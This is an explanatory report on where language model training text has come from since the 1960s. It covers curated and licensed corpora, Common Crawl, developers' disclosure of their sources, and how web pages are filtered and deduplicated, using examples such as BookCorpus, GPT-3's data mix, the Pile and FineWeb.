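# From curated corpora to web scraping: data quality and consent in language model training since 2019

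## Training text, quality and permission: the basic terms

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it by running a very large collection of writing, called a corpus, through it. Until about 2019 most developers trained on one kind of source at a time, such as news articles, Wikipedia or fiction. They then turned to text that software copies from the open web, a practice called scraping, in most cases without asking the writers. Some of the older corpora also came from scraping, and developers filter the newer ones heavily. People still argue about whether the change made training text worse and whether anyone had permission to use it. Loose vocabulary confuses both arguments. "Quality" has at least three meanings in this literature, and writers often treat "curated", "licensed", "legal" and "consensual" as one idea.

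### How a model learns from text

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each distinct token a number. GPT-2, a model OpenAI described in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and could take in 1,024 tokens at a time. A language model is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The size of a model usually refers to how many parameters it has.

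At first the weights are random and the output is nonsense. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* (2025), illustrates training with a sentence from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training software looks up the actual next token, "people", and changes the weights slightly to make it more probable in that position. It does the same for every later token in the sentence, then for the rest of the corpus. This is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Any writing can be used for it without labeling, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token in the text.

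Developers track progress with a number called the loss. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the probability of a text as a product over its tokens s₁ to sₙ, where each factor depends on the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The loss is the average of −log p over those factors. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, a token given 0.01 adds 4.6, and a token given 1 adds nothing, so a lower loss is better. Researchers measure loss on text they kept out of training, since a model could do well on its training text by memorising it. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of nine is about the uncertainty of a choice among nine equally likely tokens. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the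 last word of a long passage, GPT-2 lowered the best published perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6.

Developers wanted more text partly because they wanted bigger models. Radford and colleagues trained four models on the same corpus, and perplexity on one set of Wikipedia articles fell from 37.5 for the smallest, with 117 million parameters, to 17.5 for the largest, with 1.5 billion. A bigger model needs more text. Otherwise, the shortage of text limits its performance, and it starts to fit quirks of its training set. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, adding text usually improves prediction on unseen text if there is enough computing power. Developers soon needed more text than any library of chosen books could supply. The Office cites a 2022 model from Google researchers whose training set held more than two billion documents, including four million books that made up about a fifth of the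 set by size. The Office treats how much text is enough, and how far better prediction makes a model more useful, as open questions.

The other reason was variety. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks such as translation or summarising from examples in ordinary writing. One page in their corpus quotes a Canadian election candidate's French and then gives the English. Nobody wrote that page to teach translation, and few editors would have chosen it for a corpus, but it still provides an example of translation. The web contains more kinds of these unintended examples than a collection of news stories or novels does. The speculation held up reasonably well. GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight language modelling tests without training on any of them.

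### What Common Crawl is

Few organisations can afford to copy billions of web pages. Most developers who have described their corpora took the pages from Common Crawl, a small American non-profit that has collected them since 2008 and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after four years at Google, which had bought his advertising software company in 2003. Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), traces the project to Elbaz's worry that Google's store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". Elbaz wanted researchers and small firms to have the same raw material. The archive was first used to train language models much later. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation count of 47 large language models that came out from 2019 to 2023, which found that developers had used filtered copies of the archive to train at least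 64% of them.

The archive consists of separate crawls, roughly one a month. The latest ran from 6 to 19 November 2026. It holds 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The plain text left after software strips out the page code takes up about 7% as much space as the raw pages when both are compressed.

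Since 2017 the crawler has chosen which pages to fetch mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a website is to all the others when one follows links. A website's score rises by 1 for each site that links directly to it, by 1/2 for each site two links away, by 1/3 for each site three links away, and so on. A domain with ten sites linking directly to it and a hundred more two links away would score 60. Every page on a domain inherits the domain's score. The software then raises the score of pages it has never fetched, or has not fetched for a while, and works down the list until it fills a monthly quota. High-scoring domains get more of their pages into the crawl, but seldom all of them, and even Wikipedia is only partly included. The quota is deliberate; Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk.

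Journalists have often called the crawl a copy of the internet, a description its staff reject. In August 2023 the crawler's database listed 25 billion addresses, and a crawl of two to three billion pages covers about a tenth of them. Nobody knows how many addresses the crawler has never found. Facebook has long blocked the crawler, and the *New York Times* and a growing number of other publishers now do the same through robots.txt, a file that specifies which of a website's pages crawlers may fetch.

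The crawl is also not a fair sample, meaning one in which every page has the same chance of selection. Sites that few others link to are less likely to be included, which disadvantages communities with little presence online, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). The crawler also runs on machines in the United States, and many multilingual sites send English to visitors from there. In the July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.6% of pages, compared with 1.3% for Turkish and 0.7% for Arabic, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). It is hard to tell how much of this imbalance the crawler causes. A separate survey in the same month, which counted websites instead of pages, put English at 49.6%, so much of the imbalance may come from the web itself.

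Repetition adds a further tilt. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, all of them on Common Crawl's staff, modelled the crawls of 2020 to 2025 as repeated draws from an urn of domains. In each round the crawler draws a share c of the urn, and a share α of the urn survives to the next round. If all domains behaved alike, the overlap between two crawls t rounds apart would be c × αᵗ, which shrinks towards zero. No single pair of values fitted both the overlap between crawls and the rate at which new domains turned up. The fit improved greatly once the researchers added a permanent core, a share κ of the urn that every crawl captures:

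overlap = κ + (1 − κ) × c × αᵗ

They estimate κ at about 0.4, which means that some 40% of the domains in the crawler's pool appear in every crawl, while the rest appear only in some. A developer who combines several crawls therefore collects the same core domains repeatedly. The November 2026 figures also show repetition among pages, since only 768 million of the 2.20 billion addresses were new. The urn contains only what the crawler could reach, so the model cannot be used to estimate the rest of the web. Paris and colleagues add that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

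In *Q2 2026 Update*, Rich Skrenta (2026), the executive director, wrote that the archive should be representative of the open web in language, community and culture, and described work on languages that large web datasets tend to overlook. Apart from fighting spam, the staff do very little to select pages by content. They leave hate speech in, for instance, because somebody may want to study it. Developers therefore have to filter the pages before training and decide what good text is as they do so.

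### Three senses of quality

In the everyday sense, quality means how good the text is to a human reader. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that developers generally rate books, encyclopedias, academic papers and legal opinions highly because they are edited and full of facts. Scraped pages full of error messages and menu items are low quality in this sense.

The quality of a corpus also depends on how well it is documented, including where the text came from, who wrote it, and what the makers removed. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) is an early attempt to provide this information for C4, a corpus that Google made in 2019 by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot. The paper criticizes the minimal documentation that often accompanied web corpora, and reports that C4 contains a significant amount of text from patents and US military websites. People had been training models on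 C4 without knowing the patents were there, which was a problem even though there is nothing wrong with patents as writing.

Developers usually use "quality" to mean how well a model performs after training on the corpus, measured by loss or by scores on tasks. Text that reads well does not necessarily produce a better model. Gao (2021), at the research group EleutherAI, found that filtering Common Crawl beyond a certain strictness made a GPT-like model worse at a wide range of tasks, contrary to the common belief that stricter filtering always gives better training data. Gao guessed that a filter scores only a proxy for good text, and that selecting too aggressively for the proxy no longer yields good text.

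A corpus of nineteenth-century novels could please any reader and be perfectly catalogued, yet still train a poor model for present-day use, because older works can hurt performance on modern language tasks, as the Copyright Office notes. The page with the candidate's French is of little interest to read but useful for training. C4 was thinly documented, but developers still used it to train widely used models. Apple's researchers wrote in 2024, in a passage the Office quotes, that data quality matters much more than quantity for model performance. That claim is nearly true by definition if "quality" means whatever makes the model perform better, and it becomes a real finding only when somebody says beforehand which texts count as good.

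### Curated, licensed, lawful, consented to

Permission causes at least as much confusion. A corpus is curated when people chose its sources and described them, but the writers of the texts may know nothing about it. WebText, the corpus behind GPT-2, is a borderline case of curation. Radford and colleagues found too much of Common Crawl unintelligible, so they scraped pages behind links that users of the discussion site Reddit had voted up to a score of at least three. They called these pages "curated/filtered by humans". The Reddit users were voting for links they found interesting or funny, and had no idea that they were picking training text. The scraper copied about eight million documents, and the paper mentions no request to any of the writers.

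Text is licensed when the rights holder has given permission, either in a contract or through an open licence that lets anyone reuse the work. The rights holder is often a publisher, which may be able to license a book even if its author objects.

Copying can be lawful without permission, either because copyright has expired or because the law allows it, as the American rule of fair use sometimes does. Baack describes how Common Crawl tries to stay within fair use by collecting page code and almost no images, taking only a sample of each site, and publishing in formats that make any single page awkward to read. These precautions against a lawsuit involve no agreement with the people whose pages are in the archive.

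Consent, finally, means that the author agreed to this particular use. A text can be suitable for a curated corpus and lawful to copy without it. An editor may well choose *Pride and Prejudice* for such a corpus, and anyone may copy it without a licence because its copyright expired long ago. Austen, who died in 1817, never consented to this use, but few people would think she had been wronged. The lack of consent matters much more when the novelist is alive.

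Developers often describe web text as "publicly available", which guarantees none of the four. A dispute in November 2025 was largely about that phrase. In *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (*The Atlantic*, 2025), Reisner accused Common Crawl of passing on paywalled journalism. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, a trade-press account of the investigation, puts the number of such articles in the millions. Common Crawl replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), denying that it goes behind paywalls or logs in to any site and saying that it honours robots.txt. Its executive director had told Reisner that people who did not want their content on the internet should not have put it there. That treats publishing as consent to every later use, which the publishers deny. Common Crawl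 cannot edit archive files once it has published them. When a publisher objects, it drops the addresses from later crawls and hides them in its search tools, but the older copies remain.

Questions about the content, quality and permitted use of training text call for different kinds of evidence. Developers' papers can establish what went into a corpus, as far as the developers chose to disclose it. Auditors can examine a corpus directly to find out what the text is like, but not how it affects a model. Measuring that effect requires training models on different corpora and comparing them, which can also test whether a model trained only on permitted text performs worse. Extraction tests, in which researchers try to make a model reproduce passages from its training text, measure how much of an author's work it has retained. Surveys of websites record what site owners allow, which is probably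 the closest anyone can get to measuring consent on a large scale, although site owners are often not the authors of the content. Court rulings and statutes bear on what is lawful in a particular country, and a judge can find copying lawful even if the author objected.

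## What developers disclosed about their sources before and after 2019

People who build corpora have described their work since the 1960s, usually in a manual, licence or research paper that accompanies the text. These documents are the best place to learn who chose the texts and who gave permission.

### Corpora that came with permission

In 1963 the linguists W. Nelson Francis and Henry Kucera began putting a cross-section of American prose on magnetic tape at Brown University. The resulting Brown Corpus has 1,014,312 words in 500 samples of about 2,000 words each, all printed in the United States in 1961. *Manual of Information* (Francis and Kucera, 1964) explains how they picked the samples. Six scholars met to draw up the categories, which ran from newspaper reporting to romance fiction. Each scholar suggested how many samples a category should have, and the compilers averaged the suggestions.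 In most categories, the compilers then used a table of random numbers to choose the publication and the page on which the sample began. They found most of the candidate publications in two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island, but for some hobby and popular magazines they used the stock of a second-hand magazine shop in New York.

Francis and Kucera chose samples for the Brown Corpus "for their representative quality rather than for any subjectively determined excellence", whereas later developers ranked web pages by how good they seemed. The corpus manual also reports that copyright holders gave permission for all the copyrighted material, and it lists the details for each sample.

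The British National Corpus began in 1991 as a project of three dictionary publishers, the British Library, and the universities of Oxford and Lancaster. It has about 100 million words, 90% of them written and the rest transcribed from speech, according to *British National Corpus (BNC)*, a guide from VARIENG at the University of Helsinki. In letters collected in the British National Corpus' *Permissions Requests*, the project asked publishers for free, worldwide use of named titles for as long as copyright lasted. It would store at most 40,000 words of any title and leave out a tenth of any shorter one, so that no text was included whole. It offered no fee, partly because a single text would make up no more than 0.04% of the corpus. Anyone who received a copy of the corpus had to sign a licence that forbade passing it on. The project consulted the Society of Authors and other writers' and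 publishers' bodies before sending the letters.

A market research firm collected the speech by recruiting members of the public to carry a personal stereo for two to seven days and record their conversations. Participants signed a consent form and received a £25 gift voucher, which was more compensation than the publishers received.

This is about as close to consent as any large corpus has come. However, the letters for written texts went to publishers' permissions departments, so the text was licensed in the sense set out earlier, but individual authors may not have agreed. The letters described uses such as dictionaries, grammars and machine translation, and nobody who signed one in 1991 could have had chatbots in mind.

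Newspapers were the other main source. The Linguistic Data Consortium, founded in 1992 at the University of Pennsylvania, licenses text and speech collections to research organisations. The Penn Treebank is one of its best-known products, and the most widely used part is about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989. The newspaper's publisher made the text available, and annotators at the university marked the grammatical structure of each sentence. Researchers tested language models on the Treebank for years.

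The *New York Times* supplied a much larger collection. Sandhaus (2009), in *New York Times Article on NYT Annotated Corpus*, an in-house announcement, put it at 1.8 million articles from 7,475 issues between 1987 and 2007. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *User License Agreement for The New York Times Annotated Corpus* restricts it to non-commercial education, research and technology development. As rights holder, the newspaper could also withdraw its permission. A library record for the consortium's *The New York Times Annotated Corpus* (2008) notes that the data provider had withdrawn the corpus by February 2024. In December 2023, the *Times* had sued OpenAI over the use of its articles, but the timing alone does not prove a connection.

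### Scraping before 2019

Other researchers were already using text from the web, some of which they got through the same consortium. *LDC Corpora*, Rutgers University's list of its holdings, includes a 2006 release from Google of English n-grams, or sequences of n words. Google counted how often each sequence of one to five words occurred in about a trillion words from public web pages, and it published the sequences that appeared at least 40 times. Google did not identify the pages it had counted, but the release caused little argument about permission, perhaps because nobody could read an article in it.

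In 2014, five years before GPT-2, researchers at Stanford University used Common Crawl to train GloVe, a set of word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar ways have similar lists. The researchers reported training on 42 billion tokens of the crawl, more than 400 times the size of the British National Corpus. Word vectors retain general information about how people use words, but they cannot generate sentences or reproduce articles.

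BookCorpus is the most important exception because developers trained language models on it. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it around 2014 to help software match films with the books they were based on. They described it as 11,038 "free books written by yet unpublished authors" and gave a few statistics. In 2018, OpenAI trained the first GPT model on BookCorpus, and Google trained BERT, a model widely used for search and text analysis, on BookCorpus and Wikipedia.

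*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) was an attempt to provide the documentation that BookCorpus had never had. The official version of the corpus was no longer public, but Bandy and Vincent found the files on the original researchers' website through a security hole. The books' writers had in fact self-published them on Smashwords, an online shop for independent e-books. The original researchers had scraped every free English book there of more than 20,000 words.

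The corpus was also smaller than advertised. Only 7,185 of its 11,038 books were unique, so more than a third of the files were duplicates. The files were sorted into folders by genre, and a book listed under several genres could appear in each folder. Some 2,930 books had more than one copy, and six had five. Another 98 files were empty, and 655 fell below the 20,000-word minimum, which suggests that their text had been cut short. Romance made up 26% of the corpus. OpenAI's paper on the first GPT had correctly reported over 7,000 unique books, but it too called them unpublished.

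Bandy and Vincent found no sign that anyone had asked the writers for permission. One Smashwords author told *The Guardian* in 2016 that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". Many of the books carried notices that should have prompted someone to ask. A sentence forbidding redistribution for any purpose appears 111 times, and a reminder that the book is free but still under copyright appears 109 times. Bandy and Vincent conclude that distributing the corpus violated the copyright restrictions of many books, but they leave the exact nature of the violation to lawyers. They also matched 2,680 of the books to current listings and found that 406 now cost money. Writers who no longer wanted to give a book away had no way to remove it from the corpus.

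The number of people this affected is uncertain. Bandy and Vincent estimate about 3,490 authors, based on the ratio of authors to free books on Smashwords. They seem to have transposed two digits in the number of books. With 7,185 books, their ratio gives about 3,200 authors.

Some developers were already using text without permission before 2019. BookCorpus sounds curated because it was a collection of whole books, but it was scraped without consent. It also shows that a developer's account of its data can be unreliable when nobody can check it. For seven years, the published description was wrong about the number of distinct books and the status of their authors, and it was corrected only because of a lapse in web security.

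### From Reddit links to GPT-3

The main changes in 2019 were that scraping grew in scale and became central to the leading models. WebText, the Reddit-based corpus behind GPT-2, held about 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI explained how it had chosen the pages and later listed the thousand domains that contributed most. It did not release the text, so outsiders could learn that the *New York Times* and the BBC were among the larger sources, but not which of their articles OpenAI had used.

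Google took a different approach with C4, which it introduced in its October 2019 paper on the T5 model. The researchers filtered the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot down to about 750 gigabytes of English text, without choosing individual sources. They described their filtering rules and released software for rebuilding the corpus. In a sense this made C4 more open than WebText, since anyone with enough computing power could inspect it. But Google could describe C4 accurately without knowing much about what was in it, and the researchers did not list the websites it contained. An inventory did not appear until two years later, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

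OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, from May 2020, contains a table that is unusually informative about how its developers judged their sources. It lists five sources, the number of tokens in each, and the share of training that each supplied. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens in all. Multiplying a source's share by 300 billion gives the number of tokens the model read from that source, and dividing by the size of the source gives the number of passes through it. For Wikipedia this is

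0.03 × 300 billion ÷ 3 billion = 3 passes

and for Common Crawl

0.60 × 300 billion ÷ 410 billion = 0.44 passes.

| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Share of training | Tokens read (billion) | Passes, calculated | Passes, as OpenAI printed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 180 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 66 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 24 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
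| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 24 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Rounding can explain the difference in the Wikipedia row but not the one in the WebText2 row, so even this table is not fully consistent. The shares also add up to 101%.

OpenAI's researchers explained that they sampled more often from the sources they considered higher in quality. A given Wikipedia article was roughly seven times as likely to be used in training as a given page from Common Crawl, and more than half of the crawl's text went unused. If OpenAI had sampled the sources in proportion to their size, each would have been used about 0.6 times, and Common Crawl would have supplied 82% of the training text. So when web scraping took over, the people doing it still ranked text that humans had picked above text that software had collected, and they were willing to repeat the text they ranked higher.

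That ranking had little to do with permission. Wikipedia is openly licensed and WebText2 was an enlarged WebText, scraped in the same way, but OpenAI sampled them about equally often relative to their size. It didn't favor all books either, since it sampled Books2 no more often than the crawl by the same measure. The reason is hard to guess, because the paper describes Books1 and Books2 only as two book corpora from the internet. Together they supplied 48 billion of GPT-3's training tokens, about 16% of the total, but the paper doesn't name any of their titles, authors or source websites.

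### The Pile and Books3

EleutherAI, whose volunteers wanted to build open models comparable to GPT-3, published the Pile on 31 December 2020. It contains 886 gigabytes of English text in 22 labelled parts. Filtered Common Crawl pages make up a little over a quarter. The rest includes medical papers, computer code, court opinions, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Like OpenAI, the group chose how heavily to weight each source, and it planned three passes over Wikipedia for each pass over the crawl.

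Unlike OpenAI's and Google's papers, the paper on the Pile discussed consent directly. It distinguished between text that anyone could access, text collected in compliance with the host website's terms, and text whose author had consented, and it assessed each part of the dataset on that basis. It defined consent broadly, to include cases in which a reasonable author ought to have expected such use, but acknowledged that some parts did not meet this standard.

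One such part of the Pile was Books3, the second largest at 108 gigabytes, which held the text of nearly 200,000 books. The paper disclosed that a developer had converted them from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for pirated e-books. The Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance had Books3 taken offline in July 2023 by sending takedown notices, and by 2024 the whole Pile was also gone from its original site. Copies of both continued to circulate, and the removals did not affect models that developers had already trained on them.

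Naming Books3 gave rights holders a file to search and a supplier to complain to. A writer who suspected that her novel was in Books2 had neither. This difference gave later developers a reason to disclose less about their sources.

### An attempt to restore documentation

The most ambitious effort in the other direction was ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand volunteer researchers coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, built it in 2021 and 2022 to train an open model called BLOOM. The participants first asked speakers of each language which sources were worth having and listed each source in a shared catalogue, rather than starting from a crawl and filtering it. About 62% of the text came from these sources. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a multilingual corpus that other researchers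 had made from Common Crawl, and speakers of the languages helped set the filters for it.

BigScience also designed a governance system. It distinguished the people with rights in a text, the institutions that look after it, and the hosts that store and distribute it, so that a library or broadcaster could contribute text without giving up control. Participants asked some of the larger institutions for permission to use their texts. The group released only part of the corpus for download, and users had to accept an ethical charter before downloading it.

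ROOTS showed that it was possible to document the sources of a large corpus, though this took a great deal of volunteer labour. It achieved less on consent. More than a third of the corpus was ordinary web text, and the team took the pages of many chosen websites from Common Crawl. Giving speakers of Basque or Yoruba a say in which sites represented their language was valuable, but it did not amount to asking the writers for consent.

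### The decline since 2023

OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, stated that the training text included public data and data licensed from other companies. It did not list the sources, their sizes or their shares of the training text, as OpenAI had done three years earlier in the table above. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for not describing how it built the dataset.

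Meta followed the same course a little later with its Llama models. The February 2023 report on the first Llama listed its data sources, including Books3, and the share of each. The July report on Llama 2 referred only to a new mix of publicly available data. The long 2024 report on Llama 3.1 divided the text into broad categories such as general knowledge and code. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

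*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. The average was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. The two averages are hard to compare because only nine indicators were the same in both years, the researchers had deliberately made several of the others stricter, and the mix of companies had changed. The scores for a single year are more reliable. In 2025, companies earned an average of 31% of the available points for disclosing how they acquired their data and 15% for disclosing its basic properties, such as its size and languages. Eight of the 13 earned nothing on properties. Only IBM disclosed which licensed sources it used, although news outlets had reported for years on licensing deals between AI companies and publishers.

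IBM scored 100% on both topics, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero on both. Wan and colleagues infer that companies largely choose not to disclose, since the market evidently allows a company to be open. They also think that copyright lawsuits against developers discourage openness about training data. The two explanations are compatible. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may care more about where the text came from.

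*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) offers better evidence of a trend over time because it scores every model on the same indicators. It applies 24 of the index's indicators, all about pretraining, to 41 models or groups of models whose weights anyone can download. ChatGPT reviewed the documents first, and both researchers checked the results. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times. The score for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models fell from 6 points to 3 over six entries. Llama's score fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8, but the rise came from fuller accounts of filtering and hardware. Its score on the seven indicators about where the data came from fell from 2 to 1 to 0.

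Developers still readily report how much data they use. Of the 41 entries, 37 met the standard for disclosing the size of the data, but only two met it for the mix of languages and three for the mix of subjects. Models built on documented corpora did much better overall. BLOOM scored 14, more than any model whose developer released little beyond the weights. Three models trained on the Pile scored 16, 17 and 18, and 18 was the highest score in the sample. The Pile's makers no longer distribute it, partly because its documentation was good enough to reveal its problems.

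Islam and Zaman caution that some of the lost points may reflect careless writing rather than secrecy, because a model loses credit if its report omits something without stating that an earlier description still applies. But they included almost no models without a technical report. Llama 4 and closed models such as GPT-4 are absent from their sample, so the audit probably understates the decline.

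None of this shows what was in the undisclosed training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that nondisclosure can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. That is a reason for suspicion but far from proof, because a developer with a fully licensed corpus might also withhold its sources to avoid telling competitors what it had bought.

California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that these summaries will make developers accountable, because they describe a dataset's contents but leave out the practices, standards and reasons behind it. The GPT-3 table, for example, gives the share of training that came from each source, but not how OpenAI decided on 3% for Wikipedia and 8% for an unnamed collection of books.

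## How a web crawl is turned into training text

The GPT-3 table gives 410 billion tokens for filtered Common Crawl but does not show which pages OpenAI kept. Developers have been more open about filtering than about sources, and several teams have published their software along with the results. Their pipelines run in much the same order, with errors at every step. Software blocks some web addresses, extracts plain text from the pages, identifies the language, applies fixed rules, removes duplicates, scores the remaining text for quality and masks a few personal details.

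### From web address to plain text

Blocking addresses comes first because it takes little computation, since the software can reject a page without opening it. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus of about five trillion tokens made entirely from Common Crawl. The team combined a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, aimed at pornography, gambling and fraud, with a score for suspicious words in the address. They found that commonly used blocklists included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites, and that lists of banned words easily caught medical and legal pages. The team also blocked Wikipedia because it expected developers to add it separately, so a site's absence from a web corpus does not always mean that the site was judged unsuitable.

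The crawler saves each page as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. Common Crawl also supplies a plain-text version, which the C4 team used, but it still contains a lot of menu text and advertising. The RefinedWeb team ran a separate program that tries to extract the main content of a page. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the same approach for a 15-trillion-token corpus that Hugging Face built from 96 crawls. These programs use the page's layout to identify the main content, and they sometimes keep unwanted text or miss real writing. The RefinedWeb team wrote another filter to cut leftover lines such as "3 likes", and it discarded the whole page if the cuts came to more than 5% of the text. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) summarises research that found that combining the output of several extractors recovers far more usable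 text than the best single one.

Both teams identified each page's language with a small classifier that had learned the typical letter sequences of 176 languages from Wikipedia, and they dropped pages that scored below 0.65. C4 had kept only pages with at least a 0.99 probability of being English. A threshold that high tends to exclude pages that mix languages, and it could easily have excluded the page with the Canadian candidate's French, which gave GPT-2 an example of translation. A lower threshold lets in more pages in the wrong language. *FineWeb2* (2025), which adapts the FineWeb pipeline to other languages, catches some of these by checking for stop words, the very common words that almost any real text in a language contains. The stop word lists were compiled by counting words in reference texts, mostly from sources like Wikipedia. For some languages, those texts contained so much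 English that many of the words on the lists were English.

### Rules for lines, words and pages

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Google's paper on T5, describes the rules used to filter C4. The software kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It deleted any line containing the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a warning to switch JavaScript on. It dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages containing the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", a curly bracket, or any word on a public list of obscenities.

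Each rule also removes text it was not meant to remove. The curly-bracket rule targets stray code, but it also catches programming tutorials. The punctuation rule removes the ingredients from a recipe and most of the lines from many poems. When the FineWeb team applied only the punctuation rule to the crawl that C4 came from, the rule removed about 30% of the tokens. The team considered that excessive and replaced it with a rule that drops a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removed about 10%.

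DeepMind chose web pages for training Gopher, a 2021 model, using rules that apply to the whole page. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives the thresholds. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, so one containing all of *Pride and Prejudice*, which has roughly 120,000, would be removed. The average word length must be three to ten letters, at least 80% of the words must contain a letter of the alphabet, and no more than 90% of the lines may begin with a bullet point. The page must also contain at least two of the words *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have* and *with*, which filters out pages of keywords written for search engines.

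A second set of Gopher rules places 13 limits on repetition within a page. For example, a page is removed if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, if its most frequent pair of words accounts for more than 20% of its characters, or if repeated ten-word sequences account for more than 10%. DeepMind adopted these limits partly because language models of the time tended to get stuck repeating themselves, and it suspected that repetitive training text was a cause. The rules could remove song lyrics with a long chorus as well as spam.

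People set most of these thresholds by looking at pages and picking a number. The FineWeb team used a more systematic method. It calculated over 50 statistics for two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which trained better models, and looked for values that were much more common in the worse version. This produced 16 candidate rules. The team trained a model on the output of each and kept three: the 12% punctuation rule, a limit on repeated lines, and a rule against pages on which two-thirds of the lines have fewer than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens. This method can't detect harm to kinds of writing that the tests don't cover, such as poetry, in which short lines are normal.

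Such rules may discard many good pages. Yu and colleagues had a large language model label 5,000 pages as worth keeping or not, then looked at what each rule had dropped. Depending on the rule, the model considered between 31% and 65% of the dropped pages worth keeping, though this is one model's opinion rather than a human check.

### Finding near-duplicates

Web crawls contain many duplicates. *A Review of the Challenges with Massive Web-Mined Corpora* (Perełkiewicz and Poświata, 2024) cites one project that found about 40% of the documents in 84 crawls to be exact duplicates, and another that found 70% of paragraphs duplicated. Software can easily find exact copies by running each document through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns text into a random-looking number, and comparing the numbers. The C4 dataset was deduplicated by passage instead, with one copy kept of any three-sentence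 span that occurred more than once.

Near-copies are harder to detect than exact copies because changing a single word gives a completely different hash. Comparing every pair of documents is impractical when there are billions, so most pipelines use MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997. FineWeb's version splits each document into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. If they share 300 out of 400 distinct sequences, s is 0.75.

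The software then applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Two documents get the same smallest number with probability s. To see why, pool their sequences and find the one with the smallest hash. Any of the 400 is equally likely to be the one, and the two minimums agree only if it is among the 300 shared ones. One such comparison is a crude test, so FineWeb repeats it with 112 different hash functions and arranges the results in 14 bands of 8. It treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. With b bands of r numbers each:

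- a given band agrees completely with probability sʳ
- it fails to agree with probability 1 − sʳ
- all b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ
- the software catches the pair with probability 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

For s = 0.75, 0.75⁸ is about 0.100, and 0.900¹⁴ is about 0.23, so the chance of catching the pair is 77%. For s = 0.80, 0.80⁸ is about 0.168, and 0.832¹⁴ is about 0.08, which gives 92%. RefinedWeb used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20, which makes the cut-off much sharper but costs far more computing. The same formula gives both columns:

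| Similarity s | FineWeb, 14 bands of 8 | RefinedWeb, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

The method compares only wording, so it can flag documents that mean different things. Suppose two 100-word death notices for different people follow a template and differ in only three well-separated words. Each notice has 96 five-word sequences, and each differing word alters five of them, so the notices share 81 of their 111 distinct sequences. That makes s about 0.73, and FineWeb's settings would flag the pair 69% of the time. Chains of matches cause further losses. If document A matches C and C matches B, FineWeb puts all three in one group and keeps one at random, even if A and B would not have matched each other.

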